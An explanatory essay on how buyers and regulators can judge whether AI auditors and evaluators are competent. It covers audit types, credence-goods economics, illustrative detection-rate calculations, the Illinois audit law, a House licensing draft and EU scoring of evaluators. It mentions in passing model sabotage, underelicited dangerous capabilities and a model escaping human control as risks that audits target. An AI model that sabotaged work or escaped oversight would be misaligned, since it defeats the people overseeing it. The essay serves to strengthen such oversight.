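# How anyone could tell whether an AI auditor is competent

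## What does an AI auditor do, and what counts as competence?

An AI auditor is a person or firm outside an AI developer that examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The term includes AI evaluators, who run technical tests on a model or system. New laws are starting to make some auditing compulsory. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators read auditors' conclusions because they can rarely do the examination themselves. The systems are complex, developers keep much of the relevant information confidential, and interpreting it takes expertise. These readers depend on the auditor's ability to find what is wrong, but few of them can check that ability.

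AI auditing is a young field, and its terms are used loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of definitions. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power was used in training. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on them. Much of what is called an audit does not meet this definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI system integration, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over 66 per cent were concepts or proposals. It concluded that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

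### Four jobs under one name

Buyers face the same confusion. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a set of practitioner interviews by the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that the term "AI audit" is so loaded that it is almost impossible to know what people mean by it. He points out that a governance audit and a test for biased outcomes are fundamentally different. At least four different jobs are sold as AI audits.

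The most traditional kind of AI audit examines an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which it runs an activity. Auditors usually check it against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They read documents, interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation has assessed its risks, given someone responsibility for them, and followed its own procedures. This takes the skills of any experienced auditor, plus enough knowledge of AI to notice when a risk assessment leaves out something important. ISO (2025) says auditors need specialised knowledge in its description of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against 42001. Still, an auditor can do this job without ever running the model. A pass also doesn't settle whether the organisation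 is complying with the law. BSI, a British standards and certification body, tells prospective customers that 42001 does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

Compliance is a separate job, in which the auditor checks a system or company against particular obligations. Under the European Union's AI Act, member states designate organisations called notified bodies to do this for certain high-risk systems, of which biometric systems are the standard example. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the work as checking technical documentation, confirming that proper risk management procedures exist, and conducting tests. The obligations can also come from the developer's own published safety framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold companies to their stated policies as well as to regulation and industry practice. They cite as an early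 example the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of a report by the AI developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. A compliance auditor has to turn general duties into checkable requirements, decide how much evidence is enough, and notice when a company has worded a commitment so loosely that it could never break it.

Testing a model requires a different education, in experimental design, statistics, software engineering and the field in which people will use the system. Often no ready-made test exists. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a client in the car industry who worried that an AI assistant would distract drivers. No benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covered that, so her team had to invent one. Test results can mislead if the model saw the questions during training, which inflates its score, or if the test doesn't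 measure what its name suggests. An evaluator may also report that a dangerous ability is absent after putting too little work into elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability. Agents, AI systems that carry out long chains of actions, are even harder to test. Shea Brown, founder of the assurance firm BABL AI, says that an outside auditor often ends up testing small components one at a time and then judging that the whole system is probably safe.

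Adversarial testing, called red-teaming in AI and penetration testing in computer security, is the attempt to make a system fail. Brundage and colleagues write that the tester searches creatively for unexpected failures and chains small weaknesses into a large one, rather than working down a checklist. They add that the results depend on the tester's skill. Red-teaming also measures something different from ordinary testing. A model that misbehaves once in ten thousand normal conversations may still fail within an afternoon under a determined attack, and a successful attack does not show how often ordinary users will run into the problem.

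Someone can be very good at one of these jobs and poor at another. Fathom describes the necessary expertise as split between people trained in assurance, who know how to stay independent, weigh evidence and answer for a signed conclusion, and AI researchers and engineers, who know how these systems go wrong and how to detect it. Financial auditing offers some evidence that skill is narrow even within a single profession. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting* (Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli) studied audit partners at the US arms of the four largest accounting firms. When the audit was difficult, clients whose partner specialised in their industry were less likely to restate their accounts later. Specialisation made no such difference on simple audits, though clients still paid extra for it. This is a correlation, and restatements are an imperfect sign of missed errors. But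 all of these partners worked for the same four firms, so the firm's name on the report did not reveal this difference between partners.

Brundage and colleagues expect that, in the near to medium term, a single organisation will often lack some of the skills needed to audit a leading AI company. They propose a lead auditor who hires specialists, for example in biological weapons, and takes responsibility for the whole audit. That seems sensible, but the lead auditor then has to judge whether the specialists are competent, which is the same problem the buyer has when choosing an auditor.

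### Competence, independence, access and effort

A weak report may reflect an auditor's lack of independence rather than a lack of competence. The auditor may have found the fault and played it down because the developer pays the fee and chooses whom to hire next time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a fee that does not depend on the result is not enough to remove this pressure, since the auditor may still hope for future work or continued access.

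Access also limits what an auditor can find. As of December 2025, according to the same paper, most outside evaluators of the most capable AI systems could use them only as ordinary customers do, by sending prompts and reading the replies. Even a highly skilled evaluator can't establish from those replies how the company handled an internal security incident. A good team with three days and a small computing budget will also miss things that it would have found in three months.

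Competence is an auditor's ability to find faults, without raising false alarms, when given adequate access, time and freedom to speak. In practice it overlaps with those three conditions, because part of competence is knowing when they are inadequate. An auditor who gives a favourable opinion on a question that the available evidence could not settle has made an error of judgement, even if someone else restricted the evidence. Superficial assurance is a favourable report made without procedures able to find the faults that matter. It can come from a lack of competence, access, time or freedom to speak, and the remedies differ because, for example, better training does not help an auditor who is afraid of losing the client.

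### Why the buyer cannot tell

Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns about their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) illustrates the older categories with clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which the buyer can judge after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Car repairs and medical treatment are examples. The same expert says what the customer needs and supplies it. A customer whose car now runs still does not know whether it needed the new part, a concern that, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), "does not disappear even after repair and payment of the bill".

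An AI audit has this property to a high degree. A clean report from a careful audit can look identical to one from a careless audit. If nothing goes wrong afterwards, the system may have been sound, or it may have had faults that happened not to cause problems. If something does go wrong, the auditor can reply, often truthfully, that even a good audit misses some faults. Brown told Fathom that he feels bad for clients, who "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work".

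Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, argued that financial auditors could not show how good their work is by publishing the details of their examinations, because readers do not watch the work and have no reason to believe the description. Readers therefore rely on the firm's name. Lawsuits do not rank auditors reliably either. Courts judge whether an auditor
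delivered the level of care that the situation and the firm's reputation promised, so on Simunic and Stein's argument modest firms and excellent ones should lose cases at about the same rate. An unusual run of losses may show that a firm has slipped below its own standard, but not how high that standard was. Their argument is theoretical and assumes that courts judge well. AI auditing has even less of a track record for buyers to use. According to Fathom, a very large company looking for an evaluator simply calls one of a handful of recognised names.

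### What a clean report is worth

The standard definition of audit quality, given by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo in 1981, is the market-assessed joint probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. The definition also applies to AI if "breach" means a serious fault in a system or in the way a company manages it. Because the two parts of a joint probability multiply, an auditor who discovers 80 per cent of faults but lacks the nerve to report more than half of those has the same overall quality, 40 per cent, as a less skilled auditor who discovers 40 per cent and reports every one.

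DeAngelo expected large audit firms to do better, since a large firm that hides a fault to please one client risks losing many others. Simunic and Stein found the connection between size and the chance of discovering a fault very vague. Their objection seems right, because having a lot to lose gives a firm a reason to report what it finds, and perhaps to invest in skill, but doesn't by itself make the firm able to find faults.

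A short calculation shows how much the ability matters. Suppose that 30 per cent of systems have a serious fault, and that the auditor honestly reports whatever turns up. Two numbers describe the auditor. The detection rate is the share of faulty systems in which the auditor finds the fault, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound systems in which the auditor reports a fault that is not there. Write p for the share of faulty systems, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then, by Bayes' rule:

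chance of a fault after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose each auditor in the table below examines 1,000 systems, of which 300 are faulty and 700 are sound, and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the sound ones. Every auditor then passes 665 sound systems, and they differ only in how many faulty ones they pass.

| Detection rate | Faulty systems passed | Clean reports in total | Chance that a clean report hides a fault |
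|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 285 | 950 | 30% |
| 10% | 270 | 935 | 29% |
| 50% | 150 | 815 | 18% |
| 80% | 60 | 725 | 8% |
| 95% | 15 | 680 | 2% |

If a system has a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault before any audit, and auditors wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound systems, a clean report from an auditor who detects 80 per cent of faults lowers that chance to about 8 per cent. If the auditor detects only 10 per cent of faults, a clean report lowers it to about 29 per cent, so the reader learns almost nothing. An auditor who detects 5 per cent of faults flags faulty and sound systems equally often, so the reports give no information about which systems are faulty. A measure of competence must also include the false alarm rate, because an auditor who fails every system will detect every fault.

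Simunic and Stein use a simpler version of this formula, with no false alarms, to show what happens when the reader is wrong about the auditor. In one of their cases, half of all financial statements contain a serious error, and the reader believes the auditor would catch 99 per cent of them. The reader therefore concludes that a statement with a clean opinion has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious error. But this time the auditor did a lighter examination that catches 90 per cent, so the true chance is 9 per cent, and the reader can't tell from the opinion because its wording and signature are the same in either case.

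Experience corrects such mistakes slowly. Suppose only one hidden fault in ten ever comes to light. A buyer who relies on ten clean reports from the auditor with the 80 per cent detection rate has about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no trouble. With the auditor whose detection rate is 10 per cent, the chance is still about 75 per cent, so most of that auditor's customers would be satisfied. A developer selling a faulty system would have reason to prefer the weaker auditor, who would pass the system nine times out of ten.

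The figures of 30 and 5 per cent are illustrative. A real auditor's detection rate varies with the kind of fault, so it is more useful to measure the rate for each kind separately. Someone who reliably spots missing paperwork may be bad at finding a hidden behaviour in a model.

### Evidence about competence

Since the buyer cannot see that number, they have to rely on other evidence. The easiest to get is a credential, and people often confuse the three main kinds.

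Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to do a stated kind of assessment. The international definition, quoted in ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, also covers impartiality and consistent operation. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. People can also be certified, usually after an examination. A licence is permission from a public authority without which the work is illegal. For individual workers in the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses* distinguishes licences from certifications by who issues them. A government agency grants a licence, which gives legal authority to work in an occupation. A certification comes from a non-governmental body and does not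 give that authority.

An AI developer may hold a certificate for its management system from a certification body, which may itself be accredited by an accreditation body. ISO writes the standards but does not certify anyone. It notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. A reader has to check who holds a credential and what it covers, because accreditation to certify management systems does not show that a firm can attack a model.

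Another approach is for an expert to review the auditor's plan, the test designs and the reasons for choosing them, and judge whether these procedures would find a fault if there were one. This can show that an audit is inadequate before it starts, though a good plan does not guarantee good work. The expert also needs a detailed account of the methods, and Brundage and colleagues found that published accounts of outside assessments often left out such details. They also found that neither companies nor evaluators usually published a substantive threat model, which is an account of who or what might cause harm and how.

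The most direct evidence of competence comes from testing the auditor on systems whose true state the tester already knows. For instance, the tester can plant faults and count how many the auditor finds. With enough tests, this gives estimates of the auditor's detection and false alarm rates. How well those estimates apply to ordinary work depends on whether the test faults resemble real ones and whether the auditor tries harder than usual because it is a test.

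Finally, an inspector can review finished work by reading the auditor's files, questioning the conclusions and repeating some of the tests. This shows what the auditor did for a paying client under a real deadline, so it gives evidence of effort and independence as well as skill. The inspector needs the auditor's records and enough access to the system to repeat the tests. The inspector also has to be competent, since a fault that both of them overlook won't appear in the files.

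## Who decides today whether an AI auditor is qualified?

In most cases the company under audit decides. An Illinois law will require audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, but each developer will choose its own auditor without needing a state official's approval. Six companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 have until the end of the year to choose their auditors. Two proposals would give public bodies more say. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would create a federal licence for auditors, and the European Union's AI Office is developing a system for scoring them.

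### Audits where the developer chooses

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

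The Act covers the auditor's ability in one sentence, which requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". Its only example of competence is having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The phrase about auditing standards comes from financial auditing, where it refers to an established body of rules. Frontier AI auditing has no such rules, so the auditor and the client will largely decide between themselves what the phrase means. The example of competence is also easy to satisfy, since read literally it would cover a firm that once hired an expert consultant, even if that person has no part in the present audit. The Act does not specify how an auditor should demonstrate competence, or to whom.

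The clauses on independence are more precise. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer may still pay an ordinary fee, so the auditor can still hope for future work, which Brundage and colleagues warned about.

Much of the audit concerns documents and procedures. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, and reported on its new models, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor must also check compliance with the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer states that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor has to judge the tests behind that statement, and perhaps repeat them. A firm with only the skills for a management-system audit could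 confirm that the developer published the statement on time without noticing that it was wrong.

If a developer hires a poor auditor, only the state attorney general could sue the developer under the Act. According to Levi and colleagues, a developer that fails to get the required third-party audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general could perhaps argue that an audit by an unqualified firm does not meet the Act's requirement. A court would then have to decide what "demonstrated competence" means, probably long after people had started relying on the report. Any penalty would fall on the developer rather than the auditor.

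The Act requires the audit report to list the people who worked on it, describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. An outside expert could use this to see, for instance, that nobody on the team knew much about biological weapons. But the developer may redact the report before publishing it, on grounds that include trade secrets and cybersecurity, and it only has to send the attorney general the redacted copy. The audit clauses also don't require the auditor to hand over working papers, the internal records of what the auditor did. Without them, an official would struggle to tell whether the auditor carried out the procedures the report describes.

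The White House accord addresses competence even less. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls were working. A board committee at each company would evaluate the auditor's reports. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding" and the accord leaves open making them law later.

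In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the objection is correct on the wording of the accord. The board committee comes closest to providing a check on the auditor, but most directors are no better able than other readers to judge technical work.

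The timetable makes the problem worse. Under the deadlines that the White House published in December, the companies must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, but have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for the technical safety controls that the auditors will examine (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They will therefore be choosing auditors before they have to settle those standards, when it is hard to know which skills to look for. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

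Some developers have gone further than the accord and given evaluators access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, an invitation to a workshop in January 2027, calls this embedded evaluation. The evaluators stay independent of the developer but have access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given such access to six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask these organisations to delay publication.

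Embedding evaluators with the developer improves their access and gives them more time with the system. It also helps the developer judge how good they are. But the developer still selects the evaluators, and outsiders get little new information for comparing METR with a rival.

A frontier developer can judge an evaluator far better than a hospital or an insurer can, because some of its staff know how models fail. When it wants someone to find problems its staff have missed, it has good reason to hire the best evaluator available. That reason is weaker when it mainly wants a report to show regulators and customers, who can't tell a thorough audit from an easy one. The developer can probably tell, but outsiders can't see whether it used that knowledge to pick a rigorous auditor or a lenient one.

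### A federal licence

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a proposal in the US House of Representatives, would take part of this decision away from developers. The text of 2 June 2026, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is a discussion draft. It would require each large frontier developer to hire an "independent verification organization" (IVO) within a year of the law's enactment and twice a year after that. The developer could still choose among IVOs, but each would need a licence from the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce.

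An IVO would have a harder job than an auditor in Illinois because it would have to judge whether the developer's safety framework and safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the developer had followed the framework. Under the draft, the level of safeguards is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. An IVO would therefore have to compare, for example, the value of faster medical research with the chance of a deadly cyberattack. Skill in auditing, testing or red-teaming doesn't by itself prepare anyone to do that.

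To get a licence, an applicant would have to submit a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to assess a developer's safeguards and to check whether the developer had complied with the law. The plan would also explain how the applicant would prescribe corrective action, confirm that the developer had carried it out, and update its own methods as frontier models changed, and the director could ask for more than this.

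Before granting the licence, the director would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The director would also have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO audited had acceptable safeguards for each category of catastrophic risk. The categories are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from human control. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise the director on whether to grant or revoke licences.

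This is much more demanding than Illinois's clause, because someone other than the developer would examine the auditor's methods in advance. A panel could spot an applicant who planned to test for biological risk with only a multiple-choice quiz. But the director would be judging only a plan, and the minimum requirements for a licence don't include a track record, particular staff qualifications, or a test on systems whose faults the examiner already knows. The director could add any of these by regulation, and the licence's usefulness as evidence of competence would depend heavily on that choice.

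The finding about the plan also sets a standard that may be impossible to meet, because an audit can make acceptable safeguards more likely, but no audit method can ensure them. A director who took the wording literally would license nobody. To license anyone, the director would have to read it loosely and decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, and the draft gives no number as a guide.

After each audit, the IVO's lead partner would have to certify that the organisation was qualified to do the work. This would give an auditor who knows that the team lacks the necessary skills a reason to turn the job down, but it would do little to stop an auditor who doesn't know what the team is missing.

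The draft relies more on what happens after licensing. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it had departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- a material change had compromised its independence from the AI industry
- models that it had verified did not have acceptable safeguards, or had lacked them in the past
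- new technology had made its methods obsolete
- it had failed to meet its other duties under the same section
- it was unable to verify acceptable safeguards for some other reason.

The ground concerning models that the IVO had verified is the most interesting, because it is the only one that depends on whether the auditor's conclusions were right. Its effect depends on how often missed faults come to light, and the illustrative figures from the previous section can show this. Suppose that an auditor examines 20 systems, that each has a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault, and that the director revokes the licence if such a fault later comes to light in any system that the auditor passed. With p and d as in the earlier formula, and r for the share of missed faults that come to light:

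chance of losing the licence = 1 − [1 − p(1 − d)r]^20

| Detection rate | If one missed fault in ten comes to light | If every missed fault comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | more than 99% |
| 50% | 26% | 96% |
| 80% | 11% | 71% |
| 95% | 3% | 26% |

Most of the worst auditors keep their licences when few faults come to light, but if every fault does, most auditors with a respectable detection rate of 80 per cent lose theirs. The rule removes weak auditors more often than strong ones, but a director who applied it to every miss could soon run out of auditors. A more workable version would compare an auditor's misses with the number expected from a competent one. That requires an estimate of what competent auditors achieve, which nobody has at present.

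The same ground could encourage excessive caution, because an IVO that refused to verify any model could never lose its licence for verifying a bad one. The list does not include false alarms, although the director might be able to use the last ground against an auditor that failed every system.

It could also discourage auditors from admitting mistakes. An IVO would have seven days to tell the director if new information showed that one of its favourable findings no longer held. That report might supply the evidence for revoking its licence. Concealing the problem would also be a ground for revocation, but the director could act on it only after finding out. Aviation regulators and hospitals also want people to report their own errors, and they often treat promptly reported errors more leniently than hidden ones. The draft's list of grounds for revocation makes no such allowance.

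The draft would let the director order extra audits, including to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which would be a useful way to find mistakes before they caused harm. But it does not require a different IVO to do the repeat, and a team rechecking its own work might well overlook the same faults.

Anthropic has favoured a lighter approach. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The government could not stop a weak evaluator by revoking its licence, so the evaluator could keep working for as long as developers were willing to hire it. But a new group with a better method could start work without first persuading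 a federal official that it was adequate.

Illinois will also let a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of the Illinois Act, but only if the federal law requires independent audits under rules that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. An IVO system could well meet that condition.

### Scoring evaluators in the European Union

In Europe the developer also hires the evaluator, but a regulator can question the choice. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, a legal category for the most capable models, and reduce the risks they find. (Notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems under a separate arrangement.) The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to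 use "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators as well as their own.

The Code expects those evaluators to have significant knowledge of the risk in question, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. Its examples of relevant expertise for evaluation teams include a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation method; or three years of applied work in a relevant field. These are sensible things to look for, but they are better evidence of what people have studied and done than of how often they find a fault when there is one. A biologist with three years in a laboratory may know which information would help someone make a dangerous virus and still be poor at getting a model to reveal it.

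The Code lets a company do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company searched early enough and could not find anyone suitable, although it must then take the extra uncertainty into account. A company can hire someone who won't find much if the definition of "qualified" is too loose, but the second exception means that if the definition is too strict, the company can say that nobody qualifies and hire no one.

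The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has a growing role in settling the definition. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. It can ask why a company thought its evaluator was good enough, but it needs criteria to judge the answers consistently.

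The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, reports on an online workshop held that July. The AI Office presented a proposal as part of its work on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. It wants evaluators to have expertise in the relevant field, the skills to evaluate systemic risks, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations took part and were broadly positive, but they raised questions and concerns, asked for a clearer scoring system, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office responded with its current views, which it said might change as the field develops.

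An earlier European Commission notice, *Call for participants* (2026), explains how the AI Office chose the participants. Applicants had to show experience in conducting high-quality evaluations, a strong record of writing about the governance of evaluations, or both. These requirements make sense, since evaluators know most about what their work involves. But some of the organisations advising on the score could later be subject to it, and established evaluators might well favour criteria they already meet.

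How the AI Office combines the scores will matter too. Suppose it marks skill and independence out of ten and adds the two marks. An evaluator with ten for independence and two for skill would get the same total as one with six for each. The first would probably find very little, however honestly it reported its findings. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality in the previous section multiplies the chance of finding a fault by the chance of reporting it. If the marks roughly tracked those two chances, multiplying them would give 20 for the first evaluator and 36 for the second. A simpler solution is to require a minimum mark for each.

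The AI Office has not settled who should grade evaluators. For its January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, it asks whether there should be public tiers of qualification and who could do the grading, naming itself as one possibility. It also asks how to take account of work that evaluators cannot discuss because of confidentiality agreements. These agreements make it hard to judge evaluators by their record. The most experienced may have done their best work on unreleased models, and outsiders learn only whether the conclusion was favourable, if the developer allows even that. A regulator with legal powers to demand documents is better placed than a customer to examine this work.

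The Commission already has some experience of examining evaluations themselves. Bertuzzi's *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (2025) reported that a network of evaluators had reviewed other organisations' assessments at a Commission workshop. When the Commission runs its own evaluations, it selects the experts directly, under the rules in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. The July workshop explicitly excluded those experts, so the proposed score is meant for evaluators hired by developers.

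Martino Lena raises a problem that would remain even if evaluators were scored. Developers still partly define for themselves what counts as safe, and someone has to decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. These decisions affect the result, but developers don't have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy, or classification, that makes the choices visible without dictating them. This would also help in judging auditors, because a regulator could see, for example, that one evaluator stopped after two days and another after six weeks, which their CVs would not show.

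### Whether to license auditors now

The main argument for licensing is that one competent authority could judge an auditor for everyone who reads its reports, saving each reader the effort. The authority could also demand evidence that a customer would never see, such as working papers from confidential audits. And it could stop a bad auditor from moving on to the next client.

Suppose, as in the previous section, that 30 per cent of systems have a serious fault and that every auditor wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound systems. Suppose also that half the auditors on the market detect 80 per cent of faults, the other half detect 10 per cent, and each does the same number of audits. If a reader doesn't know which kind of auditor wrote a clean report, there is about a 20 per cent chance that the system is faulty. A licence that kept out all the weak auditors would reduce this to 8 per cent.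 In reality the difference could be larger, since developers with faulty systems have reason to seek out weak auditors.

A licensing authority would need a way to tell the two kinds apart, and the objection that methods are immature is strongest here. If the authority licensed people on the basis of plans and CVs unrelated to their detection rates, the figure would stay at 20 per cent. Readers might still assume that a government licence meant 8 per cent, and so be worse off than if they had remained suspicious. The House draft allows for changes in methods by requiring IVOs to keep theirs up to date and revoking the licences of those that don't. But officials who have to approve every element of a plan will tend to prefer familiar methods, and applicants who know this will tend to propose them.

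There is also a shortage of people. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first announcements both included METR, a small sign of how often developers turn to the same few organisations. The House draft would narrow the field further by requiring each IVO to have an adequate plan for every category of catastrophic risk. Few organisations could do this without hiring the kind of outside specialists Brundage and colleagues have in mind. A licence for a single category would let a small team of biologists audit biological risks, as long as another auditor took responsibility for the rest.

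Many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them by working for the companies that build them. The draft requires independence from the whole AI industry, not just from the client, which could exclude some of these people. In the example above, a licence that kept out half the weak auditors and none of the strong ones would lower the chance of a hidden fault from 20 to about 16 per cent. If it also kept out half the strong ones because of their past employment, the chance would return to 20 per cent, and there would be half as many auditors. Time limits seem better than a blanket exclusion. The Commission's notice for the January workshop mentions cooling-off periods, during which someone who has left a company could not evaluate it, and the rotation of individual evaluators.

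Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors but warns against making assurance so expensive that smaller developers can't take part. The House draft's audit duty mostly avoids this problem because it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Cost could be a more serious problem for small auditors. A large accounting firm can spend a year on a licence application, but a group of six specialists may not be able to.

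These objections justify care over what a licence requires, but they are weaker reasons to delay licensing. The British government has preferred to start with voluntary professional standards, which is reasonable if little depends on the audits in the meantime. In the United States, however, six of the most important AI companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Until someone else has the authority to reject an auditor, the developers will keep deciding who is qualified, using the same immature methods and the same small group of experts.

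A temporary licence for particular kinds of work would be a reasonable compromise. At first, the authority could require only a clear plan, named experts, disclosure of financial ties, and permission to inspect working papers. In return, auditors would agree to take part in tests and let the authority repeat some of their audits. The authority should describe the early licences as permission to practise rather than proof of competence, and tighten the requirements as it learns which ones predict how well an auditor finds faults. It would also have to hire people who can run the tests, and the companies and auditors they oversee would want to hire them too.

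## What does accreditation of an audit firm or testing laboratory check?

A licensing authority for AI auditors could build on a system that many industries already use. In this system, an accreditation body assesses audit firms and testing laboratories, which in turn examine their own clients. The accreditation body reviews plans and CVs and watches some of the work, but it rarely measures how many faults the firm finds.

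### From application to renewal

In Britain, one such chain runs from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the only national accreditation body the government has appointed, through BSI to the companies that BSI certifies. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. UKAS had earlier listed seven certifiers in its first group of applicants, with 12 more behind them. At the top of the chain, accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and assess one another through international associations instead of being assessed by a higher authority.

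Under UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021), an applicant states its scope, meaning the exact activities for which it wants recognition, and submits its technical documents and a description of its management system. Assessors compare these with the relevant standard. India's accreditation body, NABCB, does this with a form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which has a row for each clause of the standard. The applicant names the document that covers the clause, and an assessor marks it yes or no. This review finds missing procedures, but an applicant could pass with good procedures that its staff ignore.

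Assessors therefore visit the head office to read records, interview staff and see whether the firm does what its documents describe. They also attend real audits. The applicant gives UKAS a list of its upcoming audits, with the client and auditor for each, and UKAS picks which ones to witness. UKAS normally witnesses at least two audits by a new certifier of management systems, and together these must cover at least a quarter of the scopes the certifier has applied for. The UKAS assessor looks at how well the auditors have prepared, how they gather evidence, and whether they know the standard, their own firm's procedures and the client's industry.

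The assessor does not take part in the audit. If the auditors fail to report a breach that the assessor has noticed, the assessor tells them afterwards, away from the client, unless there is an immediate danger to health or safety. A witnessed audit can therefore show that an auditor missed a fault, which a document review cannot do. But the auditors know they are being watched, and the assessor mostly sees what they choose to look at, so they will all miss a fault in a file that nobody opens.

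Two audits are also a small sample. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 30 per cent of clients have a serious fault, and that the assessor notices every fault the auditor misses. An auditor who detects only 10 per cent of faults would have a 53 per cent chance of completing two witnessed audits without a noticed miss, compared with 88 per cent for an auditor who detects 80 per cent. If the assessor notices only half of the missed faults, the weaker auditor's chance rises to 75 per cent. An experienced assessor can also recognise poor technique when there is no fault to find, so these figures understate the value of witnessing, but it still can't give a reliable detection rate.

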